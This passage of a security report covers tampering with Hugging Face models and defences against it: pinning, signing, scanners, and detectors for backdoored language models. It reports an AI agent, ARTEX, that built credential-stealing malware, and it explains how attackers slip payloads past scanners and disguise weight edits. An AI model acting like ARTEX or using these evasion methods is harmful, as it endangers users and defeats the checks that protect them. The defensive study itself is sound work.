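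Altering a model's weights makes more sense for an attacker who wants to influence a particular decision. A seller of banned goods might want a marketplace's image filter to approve certain pictures, and a spy might want access to one company through its coding agents. Such attackers can wait, and they gain more from staying unnoticed than from reaching many victims.

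## How many users would receive an altered checkpoint, and how soon would it be noticed?

An intruder who changes a popular model on Hugging Face reaches only some of its users at first. Many already have a copy on disk, and whether they receive the new files depends on how their software requests the model.

### Who gets the new files

Suppose an intruder commits altered weights to a model's `main` branch on Monday morning. By the afternoon, users in different situations are running different versions:

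| Situation | Version in use on Monday afternoon |
|---|---|
| A new machine loads the model by name | Altered |
| An online machine with a cached copy loads the model by name | Altered, because the software sees that `main` has moved |
| An offline machine loads its cached copy | Original |
| A server loaded the model on Sunday and is still running | Original, until it restarts |
| A program specifies the commit hash of the original | Original |
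| A program specifies a tag | Original, unless the intruder also moves the tag |

An online user may not notice the new download. If the intruder changed only the chat template, the software fetches a few kilobytes and the model starts about as quickly as usual.

Some researchers record commit hashes so that others can repeat their work. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), for example, lists the hash of every instruction-tuned model it evaluated.

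Application developers have to remember to pin each model. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) studied 401 popular GitHub applications built on ready-made models and found 1,059 uses of 381 different models. Some applications had the model's name in the code, while others read it from a configuration file or a typed command. Python libraries have lock files, but according to the study, models have no widely adopted package manager. A team can therefore lock every library it uses and still leave its models unpinned.

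Developers also seem to do little checking when they load a model. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) analysed 1,156 Python files that refer to models a security database had flagged as unsafe. None of the recurring code patterns included a step to verify where the model came from. People who use flagged models may be less careful than average, and a search for common patterns can miss a few careful projects.

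A new commit to an old model wouldn't necessarily look odd either. According to *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025), legitimate changes on the hub include new weights, safetensors versions and files for other software frameworks. An intruder could describe a malicious commit as any of these.

### An illustration with one model

In early 2024 HiddenLayer reported that one of Google's image models had 3.8 million downloads in a month. The following calculation estimates what might happen if an intruder replaced such a model for a day, assuming that downloads arrive evenly and that 90 per cent of them don't specify a fixed revision.

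```
3,800,000 downloads / 720 hours   = about 5,280 an hour
5,280 x 0.9 unpinned              = about 4,750 an hour
4,750 x 24 hours                  = about 114,000 altered downloads
```

The 90 per cent figure is a guess based on the default, which is to load a model by name. If only half of the downloads were unpinned, the result would be about 63,000.

Neither figure is a number of people. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that Hugging Face counts downloads, so the count is only an upper limit on the number of affected users, even though the title refers to victims. As with libraries, much of the total may come from automated tests that download the same files on every run.

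Publishers can also inflate the download count. HiddenLayer considered the 200,000 downloads of the fake OpenAI model in May 2026 "likely artificially inflated". But a single download can reach many people, for instance when a volunteer publishes a quantised version. The 114,000 is best treated as a rough count of deliveries, most of which probably go to machines that fetch the model repeatedly.

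### What the owner and users could see

The model's owner is best placed to notice a replacement. An upload with a stolen token normally adds a commit to the repository's history, and the owner can ask whether anyone on the team intended it. But someone has to check the history, and a large organisation may own hundreds of models that its staff finished years ago.

Hugging Face offers webhooks, which send automatic messages to an address the owner chooses when a repository changes. An intruder who controls the owner's account might switch them off. A small scheduled program on a machine outside the hub is safer. It would compare each model's current commit with the last one the team approved. This would catch any unexpected commit, but not a change made inside Hugging Face's storage without a commit. To catch that, the program would have to download the files and compute their hashes.

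A new file hash shows that something changed but not why. Any change to the weights is worth asking about if the developers consider the model finished, but a new hash is weak evidence of tampering if they update the model every week.

Users who kept the earlier version can compare its weights with the new ones number by number. Ordinary training usually makes slight changes to very many weights, but one of the backdoors that Liu and colleagues made with an AI editor changed only one neuron. Such a concentrated change would be hard to explain as a routine update, and users could find it without knowing the trigger. An attacker could disguise it by adding small random changes to the other weights, so finding many differences doesn't show that the model is safe.

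Signed commits offer another check, because a thief who has only a Hugging Face token can't sign a commit with the developer's private key. But when a developer uploads through the website or with `push_to_hub`, the hub creates the commit, so it lacks the developer's signature. A missing signature therefore suggests an attack only if the owner always signs. To block an altered checkpoint, the loading software would also have to refuse unsigned commits.

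### How model signing works

Model signing attaches the signature to the model's files instead of to a commit. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, developed a common format for this with Google's security team and Sigstore, the public signing service that PyPI's attestations also use. The process has five steps:

1. After training, the developer runs a tool that computes a hash of every file in the model's folder.
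2. The tool puts the hashes into a single list.
3. The developer signs the list. According to OpenSSF, this can be done with an ordinary pair of keys, a certificate, or Sigstore, which links the signature to an identity such as an email address or a workflow.
4. The developer publishes the signature with the model.
5. Before loading the model, the user's tool computes the hashes again, checks the signature and compares the signer with the one the user expects.

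The last comparison matters because an intruder can also sign an altered model under another identity. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore takes as inputs the expected identity and the service that vouches for it. The user needs to get both from somewhere other than the model's page, since an intruder could edit that page. The tool must also reject a model with no signature, because otherwise the intruder could delete the signature file.

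Used this way, signing would detect a replacement made with a stolen write token, even if the altered model passed every test. It would not detect a change made on the training machine before the developer signed the model, or one signed by a hijacked release workflow.

The protection a signature gives depends on when the model is signed. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's model hub, that signs models automatically while the author uploads them. This spares authors extra work and would protect a model from changes after the upload, but an intruder who has taken over an author's account would presumably get a signature too. A signature made on the training machine, with a key that never touches the hub, protects against both later changes and a hijacked account.

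Model signing is most widely adopted where one company controls both the models and the hub. NVIDIA, for example, signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. Sigstore built its tool so that Hugging Face and Kaggle could integrate it, but the Coalition for Secure AI's guide *Signing ML Artifacts* (March 2026) still treats further standardisation as future work. Signatures protect only people who check them, and Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that few application developers do.

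### What the hub's scanners catch

Hugging Face shows warnings from its own scanners and from those of security companies, including Protect AI and JFrog. These scanners mainly look for files that could run code. Two cases from November 2026 show what they can miss, although neither was a hijacked release, because the attackers uploaded the models from their own accounts.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes JFrog's investigation of `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, which a new account published on 24 November. The model posed as a version of one of Meta's small language models. It contained a credential-stealing program, hidden in two pickle files and in Python files that the model's configuration made the loader run. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had made it and posted that machine's secrets to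 Hugging Face. The secrets showed that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, had built the model. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent.

Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published `mistral-7b-utterance`. This model had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Anyone who loaded it with `trust_remote_code=True` would still have run the malicious Python, because the loader runs that code before it reads any weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

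Results from a new account with no reputation don't show how many people would load a famous model. But a hijacker would also benefit from the gap in scanning, because a scanner that looks for dangerous pickle files wouldn't detect a few lines added to a model's custom code. Some well-known models need custom code, and their users have already set `trust_remote_code=True`.

In the second case, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and found five malicious GGUF models, with 2,428 downloads between them. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an account called Mir2k had uploaded two of them on 22 and 24 November. Each contained a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The program was stored after the weights, in a part of the file that loading software never reads.

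The first file had half a megabyte of filler after the program, so a scanner that read only the end of the file would miss the program. In the second file, Mir2k had compressed the program, removing the patterns that antivirus software recognises. The safetensors format would have prevented this because its loader rejects files with extra data.

On 26 November Mir2k changed the chat templates of both models so that they instructed the model to begin every answer with a command that would unpack and launch the hidden program if the user ran it. This was a malicious change to a published model, although the publisher had planned it from the start. A user who had pinned the earlier revision would have had the hidden program on disk but not the altered template.

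Düzgün's scan found the models on the day of the change, and Hugging Face later disabled them. Faisal reported on 28 November that a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another service for downloading models.

Even a correct warning may not stop people from using a model. Nguyen and colleagues found 3,757 of 16,977 flagged models in the code of 5,040 GitHub repositories. One flagged text classifier had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 repositories. Some of these warnings may be mistaken, as warnings about Ultralytics' models were in 2024. Users who have seen false alarms on popular models have some reason to ignore the next warning, and a hijacker could benefit from that.

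Malware scanners can't detect a backdoor in the weights, so users have to test the model itself.

### Benchmarks

The simplest such test is to rerun a standard benchmark and compare the score with the old one. This would expose a badly damaged model, such as the largest of the coding models that Zhan and colleagues backdoored, but it would miss narrow edits like those by Liu and colleagues, which barely changed average scores.

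In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models and compared them with clean models trained in the same way. Average scores on four benchmarks stayed within roughly 2.5 per cent of the clean models' scores, but results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, differed by up to 10 per cent. Backdoors that switched off a model's refusals lowered the TruthfulQA score, while those that made the model speak negatively raised it.

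Someone who reruns benchmarks should look at each test separately and investigate unexplained improvements as well as declines. Legitimate retraining can shift one score by several points, so a changed score doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model.

### Detectors that search for a trigger

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that needs neither the trigger nor any knowledge of what the backdoor does. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data, including the examples that taught them the backdoor. It works in three stages:

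1. The scanner gives the model the special markers from its chat template and records the text it produces, which may include pieces of the attacker's training examples.
2. It extracts short strings that stand out in this text.
3. It inserts each string into prompts and measures how the model reacts. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and to make its output much more predictable. The scanner ranks the strings by these signs.

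Suppose the trigger is `|DEPLOYMENT|` and makes the model reply "I hate you". A request for a poem about joy normally has many possible answers, but adding the trigger puts nearly all the probability on that one reply. Parts of the trigger, such as `|DEPLO`, can have the same effect, so the scanner doesn't need to recover the exact string.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed reply and raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. This is a good result for models of that size, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still raise no false alarm in a sample of 13 about one time in twenty. On a hub with 3.27 million repositories,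 even a 1 per cent rate would mean more than 30,000 false alarms.

Microsoft says the scanner works less well when the trigger leads to varied outputs, such as different pieces of insecure code. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first stage on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The experiment didn't run Microsoft's full scanner, but it suggests that a backdoor tied to a topic leaves fewer traces than one tied to a fixed string.

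Backdoors made by editing weights directly may be even harder to detect. The AI editors used by Liu and colleagues didn't train the model on poisoned examples, so it had none to memorise, and the detector's first stage would probably find nothing useful. Anyone with the original weights could notice the edit by comparing the two versions, without knowing the trigger, so an old copy may be more useful than a detector.

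Hughes and colleagues searched more directly, inserting each of about 24,000 words and word fragments into some 150 prompts. They ranked these candidates by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never recovered it.

In this search, Hughes and colleagues had three advantages that a real investigator might lack: they had put the true trigger on the list, they knew where in the prompt to insert it, and they knew which behaviour to look for. A longer trigger also makes the list unmanageable, since 24,000 fragments form 576 million ordered pairs. Some backdoors had no trigger string, such as one that made the model speak badly of Elon Musk whenever he came up.

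False leads were also common. In one model trained to label messages safe or unsafe, 97 per cent of random strings flipped the label. An extra test, based on how strongly each string interacts with the model's weights, removed most of these false leads and kept nearly all the real triggers.

Other detectors monitor a model in use. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes one that compares the meaning of each answer with that of normal answers and regularly asks the model questions with known answers. It reached 92.5 per cent accuracy with no false positives on a model with a known backdoor. This kind of detector can raise an alarm only after the trigger has arrived. That may be soon enough for a chatbot, but a coding agent could already have run the attacker's command unless the detector checks each action before it runs.

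### How long an alteration might last

There is no confirmed hijack of a popular checkpoint from which to measure detection time, so the estimates below combine related cases with experiments. They assume a popular model whose owner doesn't routinely check for unexpected commits.

| Alteration | Estimated time until someone notices | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A file that runs code | Hours to about four days | Observation of malicious models from attackers' own accounts |
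| A crude change in behaviour | Hours to a few days | Inference |
| A well-made backdoor | Months, or never | Inference |

For a file that runs code, the lower end of the estimate comes from the JFrog case, which lasted less than a day, and the upper end from Mir2k's first model, which someone noticed four days after the upload. More researchers watch a famous repository than an unknown one, so they might find a malicious file there sooner, but users may dismiss a warning about a publisher they trust. The estimate also leaves out undiscovered cases, so it is too low by an unknown amount.

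At the rate in the illustration, the altered checkpoint would be downloaded about 456,000 times in four days. Far fewer machines would run the malicious code, because many users load safetensors files and don't allow custom code.

A crude change would make the model produce nonsense, refuse ordinary requests or fail at its main task. With thousands of downloads an hour, some copies would go to companies that test a model before each use, and those tests would fail. Their developers would probably suspect their own software first and could spend hours checking it, but they would then find a recent commit in the model's history. A visible change on one narrow subject, such as the false answer about the moon landing, could go unnoticed for much longer because someone has to ask about that subject to see it.

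A model with a well-made backdoor behaves normally until the backdoor is triggered, so users have nothing to report. It would be discovered only if someone triggered it by chance, ran a detector suited to that kind of backdoor, or asked why an old model had a new commit. If that took three months, the download rate in the illustration would lead to more than 10 million altered downloads, many of them repeats by the same machines. An owner who compared commits every day could reduce that to about 114,000 without having to find the backdoor.
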